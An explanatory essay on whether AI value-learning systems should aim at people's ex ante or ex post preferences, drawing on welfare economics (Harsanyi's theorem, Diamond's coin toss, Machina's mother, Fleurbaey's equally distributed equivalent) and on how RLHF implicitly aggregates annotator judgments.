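# Should AI systems that learn human values follow ex ante or ex post preferences?

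## What ex ante and ex post preferences are, and why a value-learning system must choose

An *ex ante* preference is what a person prefers before an uncertainty is resolved, given their beliefs at the time. An *ex post* preference is what they prefer once they know how things turned out. Economists have argued since the 1960s about which should guide decisions made for a group. The question has come up again with AI systems that infer what people want and act on it.

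A traveller has booked a £1,000 holiday and thinks there is a 10% chance that she will fall ill and lose the whole sum, so she buys cancellation insurance for £80. When the day comes she is well, and she would now rather have kept the £80. Her preference has changed only because she now knows she is well. Her tastes are the same, and she made no mistake about the odds.

An AI assistant that books her next trip could learn from either preference. It could treat her purchase as evidence that she wants insurance, or treat the bad review she gave the insurer, after a holiday on which she stayed healthy, as evidence that she doesn't.

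### Prospects, utilities and two formulas

A *prospect* is an option described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is for a person, and *expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. If pounds stand in for utility, travelling uninsured has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −100. Buying the policy costs 80 whatever happens, so its expected utility is −80, which is better by 20.

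Hindsight gives the same answer if we count both ways the trip might turn out. If she stays well, she will wish she had saved the £80 premium. If she falls ill, she will be glad she bought the policy, which leaves her £920 better off (the refund less the premium). Weighting each outcome by its probability gives 0.1 × 920 − 0.9 × 80 = 20 in favour of buying, as before. Her regret if she stays well is therefore no argument against buying, because it is more likely than her relief if she falls ill but much smaller.

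To use an ex post approach before acting, the decision maker lists the outcomes that might occur, judges each as it would look once it had happened, and weights the judgements by probability. The label "ex post" invites confusion because both approaches apply at the time of choice, as the legal scholars Adler and Sanchirico (2006) warn in *Inequality and Uncertainty*. They suggest "expected social welfare" as a better name for the ex post approach and "expected individual well-being" for the ex ante one, but keep the standard terms.

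With several people there is a further step. A *social welfare function*, W, is a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one score for the group. The utilitarian version adds them up. Others favour the badly off, for instance by adding the square roots of the utilities, so that an extra unit raises the score more when it goes to someone who has little. Under uncertainty the decision maker then has two jobs, averaging over outcomes and combining across people, and can do them in either order:

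- The ex ante approach is W(E[u]): compute each person's expected utility, then apply W.
- The ex post approach is E[W(u)]: apply W to each possible outcome, then take the expectation.

Adler and Sanchirico use an example with two people, Jim and June, to show that the order matters. In the example, a policy has two equally likely results, and W is the sum of square roots.

| | State A (50%) | State B (50%) | Expected utility |
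|---|---|---|---|
| Jim | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| June | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| W | 2 | 5 | |

The ex ante value is √6.5 + √2, or about 3.96. The ex post value is the average of 2 and 5, which is 3.5. Without the policy, both people have 3.7 for certain, worth 3.85 on either approach. So an ex ante planner adopts the policy and an ex post planner rejects it, though they agree on the people, the probabilities and W. The difference comes from June's zero in state A. An ex post planner scores that zero directly, while an ex ante planner first averages it with her 4 in state B.

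With a plain sum in place of the square roots, the expected utilities add up to 8.5, and the totals in the two states, 4 and 13, also average 8.5. The two values must match because the same grid of numbers gives the same total whether one works along the rows or down the columns first, as Fleurbaey (2009) also points out in *Assessing risky social situations*. They still match if each person's utility is given a fixed weight, since E[a₁u₁ + a₂u₂] = a₁E[u₁] + a₂E[u₂].

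Adler and Sanchirico also prove the converse. If the two approaches give equal values for every possible policy, W must be a weighted sum plus a constant. Intuitively, if the approaches agree on a fifty-fifty gamble between any two distributions of utility, W at the midpoint of those distributions must be halfway between its values at the two ends, and a function with that property everywhere cannot curve.

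The calculations above all used a single set of probabilities. Now suppose two friends bet on a match, each 80% sure of their own team. The winner gains 10 units of utility and the loser loses 12, because losing to a friend stings. Each expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6, so their expected utilities add up to 11.2. But whichever team wins, the actual total is −2. So even if we simply add up utilities, the bet is good ex ante and bad ex post. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) sets out the general result that planners can hold to both criteria when everyone uses the same probabilities, but the two are logically incompatible when people differ in both their beliefs and what they want.

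### What drives the two apart

A weighted sum with shared beliefs and steady tastes produces no conflict between ex ante and ex post preferences. Conflicts have three possible sources, which call for different remedies.

One is a concern for how luck is distributed. This concern separates the two planners in the case of Jim and June, and not only when W uses square roots. Adler and Sanchirico show that for every W that favours equality, the two approaches disagree on some choices. Strictly speaking, the disagreement comes from the curve in W, and it can arise even when everyone ends up equally well off. Suppose the choice is between 100 units each for certain and a coin toss that leaves both people at 0 or both at 200. Expected utilities are the same, so an ex ante planner is indifferent. With square roots, an ex post planner scores the certain option at 20 and the toss at about 14.

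False or differing beliefs can also make ex ante and ex post preferences diverge. If the traveller's real chance of illness is 2%, her expected loss is £20, and she is paying £80 to avoid it. Her ex ante preference is then mistaken, not just formed before the outcome is known. Starr's *Optimal Production and Allocation Under Uncertainty* (1973) examines the problem for whole markets and credits the economist Jacques Drèze with first drawing the distinction. In Starr's model, people trade claims on goods that sellers deliver only if a certain event occurs. Trade can reach a point where nobody's expected utility can rise without somebody else's falling, and economists had treated that as the ideal. Starr objected that "we are not so much interested in expectations as in results". He proved that if traders' probabilities for the event that occurs differ enough, some other division of present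 and future goods would have left at least one of them better off and none worse off. If their probabilities differ enough for every event, a misallocation of this kind will follow whatever happens, so an observer can predict it in advance.

The remaining source is a change in tastes. Suppose the traveller books a week of nightclubs in January and by August wants only quiet. Her utility function has changed, though she has learned nothing new about the resort and luck played no part. Neither formula settles which version of u to use. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that aligning a system to a snapshot of preferences may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. It adds that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only test, we can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want.

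In practice these sources are hard to tell apart. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) describes a user who asks a language model to plan a visit to a city she doesn't know. Visitors there tend to prefer either museums and historical sites or restaurants and cafes, and she can't yet say which she prefers. Any preference she states before leaving is partly a guess. If she gives a different answer when she returns, she may have discovered a taste she always had or acquired a new one, and the system can't tell which from her two answers alone.

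### How systems learn values, and when they ask

*Value learning* means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or statements, so that a system can act on it. People can rate an outcome or an output with a number, or compare two things and say which is better. The system can also observe choices, such as purchases, clicks and demonstrations, and infer the preferences that would explain them.

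Working backwards requires a model of how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common one, Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

The probability of a choice c grows with its expected utility. The parameter β measures how reliable the chooser is. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows the chooser almost always picks the option with the highest expected utility. To explain what a person did, the model must calculate expected utility from that person's own probabilities. Suppose two travellers buy the £80 policy. One thinks illness has a 10% chance and would feel the lost holiday as a loss of £1,000. The other thinks the chance is 50% and would feel it as a loss of only £200. Both put the expected loss at £100, so both buy, and a system that records only the purchase can't tell which traveller thinks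 illness is more likely and which has more to lose. Choices made under uncertainty reveal ex ante preferences, including any errors in the beliefs behind them.

Chatbots learn mostly from comparisons, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response a score r and models the probability that someone prefers response y to response y′ as σ(r(y) − r(y′)). The function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Finally, developers train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

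An annotator comparing two responses chooses one after reading both and before anyone has acted on either. For a joke, this timing hardly matters, because reading it is the outcome. For mortgage advice, the outcome may be years away, and the annotator is forecasting it, often without ever having to live with it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that evaluators might instead judge whole dialogue sessions or long-term interactions with the same user. Either would move the judgment closer to the consequences, and people give hindsight feedback after the consequences arrive. Every preference dataset is collected at some point relative to the outcome, so whoever designs the questionnaire has already taken a position on which preferences count.

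There is direct evidence that annotators' forecasts affect their answers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which researchers used priming to change what people believed about an AI agent's abilities, which caused a statistically significant shift in their preferences. A labeler who assumes that the trained agent will act flawlessly may prefer a path that is best for a flawless agent but disastrous for a clumsy one. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that evaluators often prefer an unfinished stretch of reasoning because they anticipate a good continuation.

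A developer can also collect preferences from two moments and keep them apart. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) does this for robots that people interrupt and correct. It fits one value function to preferences from before the intervention, to capture when a person steps in. It fits a second, independent one to the person's preference for the corrected behaviour over the robot's plan, to capture how they step in. The paper separates preferences at the intervention, which is not quite the same as the moment when an uncertain outcome becomes known. The design avoids combining two kinds of evidence into one score, but the developer still needs a rule for choosing when two such scores recommend different actions.

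### Combining many people's answers

Annotators also disagree with one another. *Social choice theory* is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision, and Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use it to decide whom to ask, in what format, and how to combine the answers. The method of combining answers can change the result. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, A, B and C. The Borda count, which awards points by position, puts C first, instant-runoff voting puts A first, and ranked pairs, another well-known method, puts B first.

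RLHF already contains a voting rule of this kind. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, the standard procedure ranks responses by their Borda scores, meaning how often each would beat a randomly drawn rival across the population of annotators. This favors broadly acceptable responses over ones that some people love and others hate. Developers seldom choose the rule deliberately. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) observes that RLHF resolves disagreement between annotators only implicitly, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a "hidden ballot in the loss function". Explicit alternatives exist, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of their links to social choice theory are not yet settled practice.

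When researchers write down a welfare objective, it is often a sum. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses Harsanyi's 1955 theorem to justify adding up users' utilities. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) also uses a weighted sum of expected utilities, but adds a stricter test called uplift, which a system passes only if it raises the expected utility of every type of user. This test is ex ante, because a user whose expected utility rises may still end up worse off. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) reviews work that trains one system for several parties under Nash objectives, which use the product of the parties' utilities, or egalitarian objectives, which use the utility of the worst-off party. Neither is a sum, so under uncertainty it again matters whether the system takes expectations before or after combining the parties' utilities.

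Changes in people's preferences over time get less attention than disagreement between people. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that current fine-tuning methods treat preferences as both static and homogeneous, and that this remains a problem even in pluralist frameworks.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish aggregation over uncertainty (E in the notation above) from aggregation over people (W), and argue that choosing a procedure is itself a moral decision. A developer who trains a system on anything other than a weighted sum must choose whether to apply E or W first.

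## One good, two claimants: Harsanyi, Diamond and the coin toss

A weighted sum would spare the developer that choice, and there is a well-known argument that a rational planner has to use one anyway. The economist John Harsanyi published it in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It has three assumptions:

- Each person ranks prospects by expected utility.
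- The group, or a planner acting for it, also ranks prospects by expected utility.
- The ex ante Pareto principle holds. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, the group ranks it at least as high, and if it is also better for someone, the group ranks it higher.

The group's utility is therefore a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ. The theorem doesn't imply that the weights are equal. Concluding that they are requires a further judgement about how one person's scale compares with another's.

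### Why the sum follows

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a simple proof in which the outcomes are pieces of fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana counts as 1 and a coconut as 0 on each person's scale. Suppose Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), so an apple has utility 0.6 for her. Suppose also that, by the same test, a strawberry has utility 0.8 for Bob. On the group's scale, both getting a banana counts as 1 and both getting a coconut counts as 0. The problem is to find the group's utility when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

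In one coin toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Either toss gives Ann a 50% chance of her apple and Bob a 50% chance of his strawberry. Both people are indifferent between the tosses, so by the Pareto principle the group must be indifferent too. By assumption, the group's utility for a toss is the average of its utilities for the two results. Two coconuts have utility 0, so half the utility of (apple, strawberry) equals half the utility of (apple, coconut) plus half the utility of (coconut, strawberry). Doubling both sides shows that the utility of giving both people their fruit equals the utility of giving only Ann hers plus the utility of giving only Bob his.

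Let a be the group's utility when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and b its utility when they swap. If Bob has a coconut regardless, replacing Ann's apple with a 60% chance of a banana makes no difference to either of them, so (apple, coconut) must be worth 0.6a. Likewise, (coconut, strawberry) is worth 0.8b. The total is 0.6a + 0.8b, a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's.

Harsanyi took the result as support for utilitarianism, but many later readers took it as bad news, according to Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015) in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*. A planner who wants to give the badly off more priority than a weighted sum allows must give up either expected utility for the group or the Pareto principle. They call this a choice between "irrationality and paternalism". In the case of Jim and June, the planner who used W(E[u]) gave up expected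 utility, and the one who used E[W(u)] gave up the Pareto principle.

There is also a doubt about what the theorem's numbers mean. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's utilities come from preferences between gambles, and we need a separate argument to show that they measure how well a life is going. This is not an objection to the theorem's premises, but the economist Peter Diamond did object to one of them.

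### Diamond's coin

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Most people would toss a coin. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, use this case to present the objection that Diamond raised in 1967. If the kidney is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and going without is worth 0, the options look like this:

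| | Give it to Ann | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| Tails | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| Expected utilities | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 |
| W(E[u]), square roots | 1 | 1.41 |
| E[W(u)], square roots | 1 | 1 |

The plain sum is the same for the toss and the gift. Unequal weights wouldn't help, because the sum would then be highest when the kidney goes to the patient with the larger weight. No weighted sum makes the toss strictly best. Diamond thought this was wrong, because the toss gives Bob a "fair shake" and the gift does not.

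The ex ante rule ranks the toss above the gift, as Diamond does, scoring the toss at √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, and the gift at 1. The ex post rule scores both at 1, as the plain sum does, even though it uses the same square roots and is just as averse to inequality. Whichever way the coin lands, one patient has a kidney and the other has none, just as with the gift. So Diamond's objection also applies to egalitarians who work ex post, however strongly they favour the badly off.

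Diamond objected to the averaging step in Harsanyi's proof. He denied that a toss's value to the group must be the average value of its possible results. The assumption he rejected implies statewise dominance, which here means that two options are equally good if their results are equally good however the uncertainty resolves. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the kidney, just as she would if it were simply given to her. If it lands tails, Bob gets it instead, which is neither better nor worse. By dominance, the toss can't be better than giving Ann the kidney, but Diamond says the toss is better.

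One can also get the 1.41 without any egalitarianism in W. Suppose each patient values a chance p of the kidney at √p, so that half a chance is worth about 0.71 of a kidney. A planner who adds up these values gets 1.41 for the toss and 1 for the gift. Bradley and Stefánsson favour an explanation along these lines, in which chances are goods in their own right and each extra bit of chance is worth less than the last. But people's attitudes to risk can also make the toss worse than the gift. If each patient values a chance p at p², half a chance is worth only a quarter of a kidney. The toss is then worth 0.5 in total, and the planner should give the kidney to one of the patients without tossing a coin. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that, if the planner respects the ex ante Pareto principle and the patients share an attitude to risk, the toss is better exactly when the planner is more averse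 to inequality than the patients are to risk.

Suppose the toss delays surgery, so that the kidney is worth only 0.9 to the winner. Whoever wins then gets 0.9, when Ann could have had 1 without the toss. However the coin lands, an impartial planner will think the toss turned out worse than giving Ann the kidney outright. Yet under the ex ante rule the toss still scores higher, by 2√0.45, or about 1.34, to 1, and it would do so as long as the delay destroyed less than half the kidney's value. Some people will think an equal chance justifies a little waste, but half the kidney's value is a lot to lose for it.

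### Machina's mother

Suppose the coin comes up heads, so Ann wins, and the planner then applies the ex ante rule to the new situation. Giving Ann the kidney scores √1 + √0 = 1, while tossing again scores 1.41. Under the rule, the planner should therefore toss the coin a second time and, by the same reasoning, a third.

If tossing the coin doesn't reduce the kidney's value, the planner never hands it over. If each toss reduces that value by a tenth of the original, a planner who always treats the next toss as the last will toss eight times. The kidney is then worth 0.2, and the rule no longer favours another toss.

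Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, illustrates this with a mother who has one sweet and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the sweet, and that she now faces exactly that choice. She replies that he has already had his chance.

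Most parents will side with the mother, but explaining what is wrong with Benjamin's argument is harder. He assumes that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, which decision theorists call *consequentialism* (a narrower idea than the moral theory of that name). His mother thinks the past matters. Abigail won the sweet in a fair draw that Benjamin could have won, so in his mother's view Abigail should have it.

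The dispute goes back to the *independence axiom*, one of the axioms behind expected utility. Under this axiom, if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. In a related version for indifference, if the mother doesn't mind which child gets the sweet, she can swap one child for the other in any part of a gamble without making it better or worse. The coin toss gives Abigail and Benjamin each a half chance of the sweet. Replacing Benjamin with Abigail turns it into a certainty that Abigail gets the sweet. So a mother who obeys the axiom can't strictly prefer the toss to giving the sweet to one child outright.

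Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, explain why violating the independence axiom leads people to break their plans. Suppose someone looks only forward and also wants to carry out her earlier plan. After heads, she must then choose what she planned for heads. Because she looks only forward, that choice ignores how likely heads was and what would have happened on tails, so her plan for heads must ignore them too. This is roughly what independence requires. An ex post planner easily satisfies both conditions. If Abigail and Benjamin are equally deserving, E[W(u)] gives her no reason to toss the coin, or to toss it again after it lands.

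So the mother can't prefer the coin, look only forward, and be sure of sticking to her plan all at once. In *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, Trautmann and Wakker (2010) argue that anyone who cares about fair chances as well as fair results must choose between consequentialism and time consistency. They expected that people would often keep consequentialism and lose time consistency, because people see the whole draw beforehand but only the actual result afterwards. Laboratory experiments have since found preference reversals of this kind.

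Grant (1995) shows in *Subjective Probability without Monotonicity* that preferences like the mother's can still rest on a single consistent set of probabilities.

### Can she refuse a second toss?

One way out is to foresee the problem and plan around it. Suppose a third patient, Carol, could have the kidney at once, at its full value of 1, while tossing a coin between Ann and Bob would reduce its value to 0.9. Before the toss, the ex ante rule scores the toss at 1.34 and giving the kidney to Carol at 1. But if Ann wins, giving her the kidney scores √0.9, or about 0.95, while giving it to Carol still scores 1. A planner who looks only forward will therefore ignore the result and give it to Carol. If she foresees this, she will skip the toss and give Carol the kidney at the start.

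This example is adapted from Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (2025). They think something has gone wrong here. People often toss coins to treat each other fairly, and they usually abide by the result. On their account, the toss gave Ann and Bob something of value, an equal chance, which they keep however the coin lands. Giving the kidney to Carol after all would take that chance away from them. The planner who honours the result is therefore choosing what is best at that moment, given what she has already done, rather than following a plan she no longer believes in.

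They use the same idea to answer Benjamin. If the mother tosses again when Abigail wins the first toss, Benjamin's overall chance is ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, and Abigail's is ¼. Evaluated before the first toss, that policy scores √0.75 + √0.25, or about 1.37, which is less than the 1.41 for a single toss. So a second toss is worse even under the ex ante rule, as long as the planner applies the rule once, to whole policies, and doesn't start afresh after the coin has landed.

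This works against a second toss that only Benjamin can ask for, but not against a mother who would toss again whichever child had won. Her children's chances stay at ½ each, and her policy scores 1.41, the same as a single toss. Ruling it out requires another reason, such as one Bradley and Stefánsson mention from the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen, that the winner of the toss now owns the good and the loser no longer has a claim to it. That seems closer to what a parent means, and it has little to do with equalising chances.

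Trautmann and Wakker look at the same problem from the loser's side. In their game, a random device proposes giving a whole pie either to a responder or to another player, with equal probability. If the responder rejects the proposal, nobody gets anything. Suppose the device picks the other player. A responder who cares only about the final division may well refuse, because she gets nothing and someone else gets the whole pie. One who counts past chances can accept, because she might have had the pie herself. An organisation can also help by binding people in advance, for instance with a contract that commits colleagues to a fair rotation of attractive jobs. The mother could get the same effect by giving the sweet to a neighbour with instructions to follow the coin.

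A planner who wants to use a coin for fairness must decide who gets the good on heads before she knows how the coin landed. Stranger still, if someone offers to tell her the result first for free, she should refuse. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this. The information can't help her choose a better recipient, since she has no preference between the two, and learning it would stop the coin from making the choice fair. In most other settings, turning down free information looks like a sign of muddled preferences.

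### Deciding early or late

The mother's difficulty is that her rule leads to different choices before and after the toss. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, asked which rules avoid this problem. His theorems concern rules that pick one division of utility from a set of feasible divisions. Suppose a group doesn't yet know which of two such sets it will face. It can agree now on what to do in each case, or wait and apply the rule once it knows.

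A carer has one day to share between Ann and Bob. A full day of help would be worth 4 to one of them and 1 to the other, and a coin toss will decide which is which. The group might use a rule that gives both people equal utility, as high as possible. If it applies the rule after the toss, it will give a fifth of the day to the person who gains more from it and four-fifths to the other, so each gets 0.8. If it applies the rule to expected utilities before the toss, it will promise the entire day to whoever turns out to gain more, so each has an expected utility of ½ × 4 = 2. Deciding before the toss gives both of them much better prospects, though whoever loses will get nothing and may wish the group had waited.

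A rule that maximises the sum of utilities gives the whole day to the person who gains more, whether the group applies it early or late. Myerson's linearity condition requires that timing make no difference to anyone's expected utility. His first theorem shows that a rule must be utilitarian if it satisfies this condition and never wastes an opportunity to make everyone better off. His second theorem relaxes linearity to concavity, which requires only that nobody expect to lose by deciding early. It also requires that removing options the rule would not have chosen leave its choice unchanged. The rules that satisfy these conditions are the utilitarian ones and the egalitarian ones, which equalise people's gains.

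Myerson derives utilitarianism from the requirement that timing shouldn't matter, without Harsanyi's assumption that the group has preferences over prospects and ranks them by expected utility. Someone who finds Diamond's coin convincing can fairly reply that timing does matter, since a person can only be given a chance before the outcome is settled. But then anyone who says "use this welfare function" must also say when to apply it.

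### Putting the unfairness into the outcome

In 1991, the philosopher John Broome defended Harsanyi's framework by arguing that the table's description of the results is incomplete. If Ann receives the kidney without a draw, Bob has been treated unfairly, which makes the result worse. Bradley and Stefánsson compare this with the difference between getting something honestly and dishonestly.

Suppose being passed over without a draw is a harm of 0.2 to Bob. The gift is then worth 1 to Ann and −0.2 to Bob, a total of 0.8. The toss totals 1 whichever way it lands, so it ranks higher on a plain sum. This ranking also satisfies dominance, because when the coin lands heads the toss leads to a better result than the gift, even though Ann has the kidney in both.

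The new description also explains why the mother has no reason to toss the coin again for Benjamin. He has had his chance, so giving Abigail the sweet no longer wrongs him, and a second toss would gain nothing. If reopening a settled draw wrongs the winner, a second toss would make things worse. This is the same point as the mother's reply, but it is now included in the utilities. She no longer has to look back at the first toss, because the outcomes she chooses between now include it.

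If any difference can count as making two outcomes distinct, no pattern of choices breaks the axioms, and a theorem that rests on them rules nothing out. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples could say that an apple chosen over a banana is a different thing from an apple turned down for a cherry, and her preferences would no longer be circular. Broome saw this danger and answered it by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other.

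That restriction keeps the axioms from being empty, but to apply them to the kidney, one must already have decided whether it is rational to care if Bob had a chance. If it is, the sum includes fairness and is higher with the coin toss; otherwise it is the same with or without the toss. Broome's reply therefore saves Harsanyi's formula, but the formula can no longer be used to argue against Diamond that fair chances don't matter.

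The formula still constrains a planner's choices. If she puts the harm at 0.2, she should accept a toss that reduces the kidney's value to 0.85 and refuse one that reduces it to 0.75. She must also use the same figure whenever the unfairness is the same. The square-root rule, by comparison, would have let her waste almost half the kidney's value.

The new descriptions cause trouble for Harsanyi's proof, which depends on using the same result in different prospects. The result "Ann gets an apple, Bob gets a coconut" appears first as one outcome of a coin toss and then as a certainty. If getting a coconut after losing a fair toss differs from being given one outright, these are two different results and the proof's steps no longer follow. One could restore the proof by asking the planner to rank prospects such as being certain to lose a fair toss, but no such prospect exists. Similarly, Bradley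 and Stefánsson (2023) say that Broome's reply leaves open whether one can redescribe the outcomes without contradiction.

It is also unclear whose harm the 0.2 measures. Bob may never find out that there was no draw, or may not care. If the planner subtracts it from his utility anyway, his utility no longer represents his preferences, and the Pareto principle loses some of its appeal as a way of respecting his wishes. If she instead treats the unfairness as bad in itself and subtracts it from the group's total, she can violate the Pareto principle. For example, an official may have secretly picked a favourite, with each patient thinking there is a 50% chance of being the one. If both patients are indifferent between that and a coin toss, the principle requires the group to be indifferent too, but a planner who thinks favouritism is bad in itself will prefer the coin.

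Fleurbaey and colleagues agree that richer descriptions largely answer Diamond's objection, but they object that Broome's version is too abstract to apply. It leaves open how much priority the worst-off should get and how far the planner may depart from people's own preferences between gambles. Their own framework lets the value of a result depend explicitly on what might have happened instead, which permits more rules than Harsanyi did. They then require separability, meaning that a decision that affects only some people should not depend on how well off everyone else is, including people who died long ago. If this requirement is strong enough, the planner must again choose between giving priority to the worst-off and respecting what people prefer before they know how things will turn out.

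## A gamble everyone accepts and someone must lose

Ann and Bob can each have 5 units of utility for certain, or take a gamble in which a fair coin decides who gets 10 and who gets 1. Each expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 from the gamble, so both want it. They agree about the odds, so their unanimity doesn't depend on differing beliefs. Neither is making a mistake, but one of them is certain to end up with 1 instead of 5.

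Suppose the planner thinks it better for both people to have 5 than for one to have 10 and the other 1, whoever gets the 10. She should then take the gamble under the ex ante Pareto principle, because both people prefer it, but refuse it under statewise dominance, because she thinks the result is worse than 5 each whether the coin lands heads or tails. She must give up the Pareto principle, dominance or her preference for equality. Harsanyi's theorem showed a similar conflict, but it assumed expected utility for the group, while this argument needs only dominance.

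Fleurbaey gives a larger-scale example. Suppose climate change will either benefit the high latitudes and harm the low ones, or do the reverse. Suppose also that in both cases the final distribution of well-being will be much worse than it would be without climate change. If nobody's expected utility falls, an ex ante egalitarian must call the change harmless while knowing that it will end in catastrophe.

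### What an unequal result is worth

The *equally distributed equivalent* of a result is the level of utility that would be just as good for the group if everyone had it. For a planner who uses square roots, √10 and √1 average about 2.08, and 2.08² is about 4.33. She therefore thinks 10 and 1 no better than 4.33 each, although the average is 5.5. The general formula is

e(u) = φ⁻¹( [φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ)] / n )

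where φ is the square root in this case and φ⁻¹ undoes it. Fleurbaey proposes ranking prospects by the expected value of e. The gamble leads to an equivalent of 4.33 whichever way the coin lands, so its expected value is also 4.33, and the planner should keep the 5 each.

Now suppose Ann and Bob both get 10 on heads and both get 1 on tails. Neither result contains any inequality, so the equivalents are 10 and 1, which average 5.5. The planner accepts the gamble, as Ann and Bob want her to. The table also includes a gamble in which each of them tosses a separate coin for 10 or 1.

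| | 5 each | One wins, one loses | Separate coins | Both win or both lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W(E[u]), sum of square roots | 4.47 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| E[W(u)], sum of square roots | 4.47 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| E[e(u)] | 5 | 4.33 | 4.92 | 5.5 |

The first two rules score the three gambles identically because they depend only on each person's own odds, which are the same in all three. An ex post planner who adds up square roots refuses even the shared gamble, because she is more cautious on Ann and Bob's behalf than they are themselves. The expected equivalent avoids this because squaring turns each result back into units of utility before the planner averages over heads and tails, so the square-root curve affects only differences between people.

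Fleurbaey applies the rule to a hazard that, if it strikes, gives each of two people a 50% chance of dying. Under the rule, preventing the hazard is most urgent if it would certainly kill exactly one of them, less urgent if their risks are independent, and least urgent if they would live or die together. Many people instead feel that a disaster with many deaths is worse than the same expected number of deaths spread out. He suspects they are worrying about the survival of later generations, whom his model already counts.

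In *Evaluating risky prospects*, Bovens (2014) leaves more of this to the planner, who may also apply the square roots to the average utility in each state if she wants to avoid a state in which everyone does badly. The shared gamble then scores 4.33 and the gamble with one loser 5.5, the reverse of the scores in the bottom row. Bovens suggests that avoiding catastrophe may matter more when the worst outcome is death, and avoiding inequality when it is financial ruin from medical bills.

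### The axioms and their price

The expected equivalent is more than a convenient formula. Fleurbaey proves that a planner must use it if she accepts three conditions:

- Statewise dominance holds.
- When there is no risk, an option that is better for everyone is better for the group.
- When everyone will be equally well off however the uncertainty resolves, the group follows their expected utilities.

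The proof starts with the definition of the equivalent, by which 10 and 1 in the original gamble is as good as 4.33 each. By dominance, the planner can therefore replace the results on both heads and tails with 4.33 each. No inequality remains, so she can apply the third condition, and 4.33 each is worse than 5 each. For any other prospect, she also replaces every result with its equivalent and compares the expectations. She doesn't have to assume that the group ranks prospects by expected utility, because the averaging comes from Ann's and Bob's own preferences.

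The conditions leave open how much the planner dislikes inequality. If e is the average, she is a utilitarian, and if it is the lowest utility, she looks only at the worst-off. She could also weight people by rank. If she puts two-thirds of the weight on whoever is worse off and one-third on whoever is better off, utilities of 10 and 1 are as good as 4 each. Rank weights let her respect ex ante preferences more often than square roots do. As long as a gamble can't change who is ahead, everyone's weight stays fixed, so ex ante and ex post don't conflict. Fleurbaey shows that, for an impartial planner whose rankings don't jump, only rank weights have this property.

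But any version that favours equality has a problem when only some people take a risk. Suppose Bob keeps his 5 and Ann alone gambles on 10 or 1. With square roots, an outcome of 10 and 5 is worth 7.29 each, while 1 and 5 is worth 2.62 each. The average is 4.95, so the planner refuses. Yet Ann wants to gamble, Bob is unaffected, and this time it isn't certain in advance that anyone will lose. The planner would let Ann gamble if Bob didn't exist.

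Fleurbaey proves that the planner has no room for a preference for equality even under the obvious remedy, which is to require it to follow the preferences of those who share a risk and ignore anyone whose position is certain. Suppose a third option gives both people 7.3 on heads and 2.65 on tails. Under the new requirement, Ann's solo gamble beats a safe 5 each, because Ann expects 5.5. The safe 5 each beats the third option, from which each person expects only 4.975. The solo gamble should therefore beat the third option. But by dominance the third option should win, because it is better on both heads (7.3 to 7.29) and tails (2.65 to 2.62).

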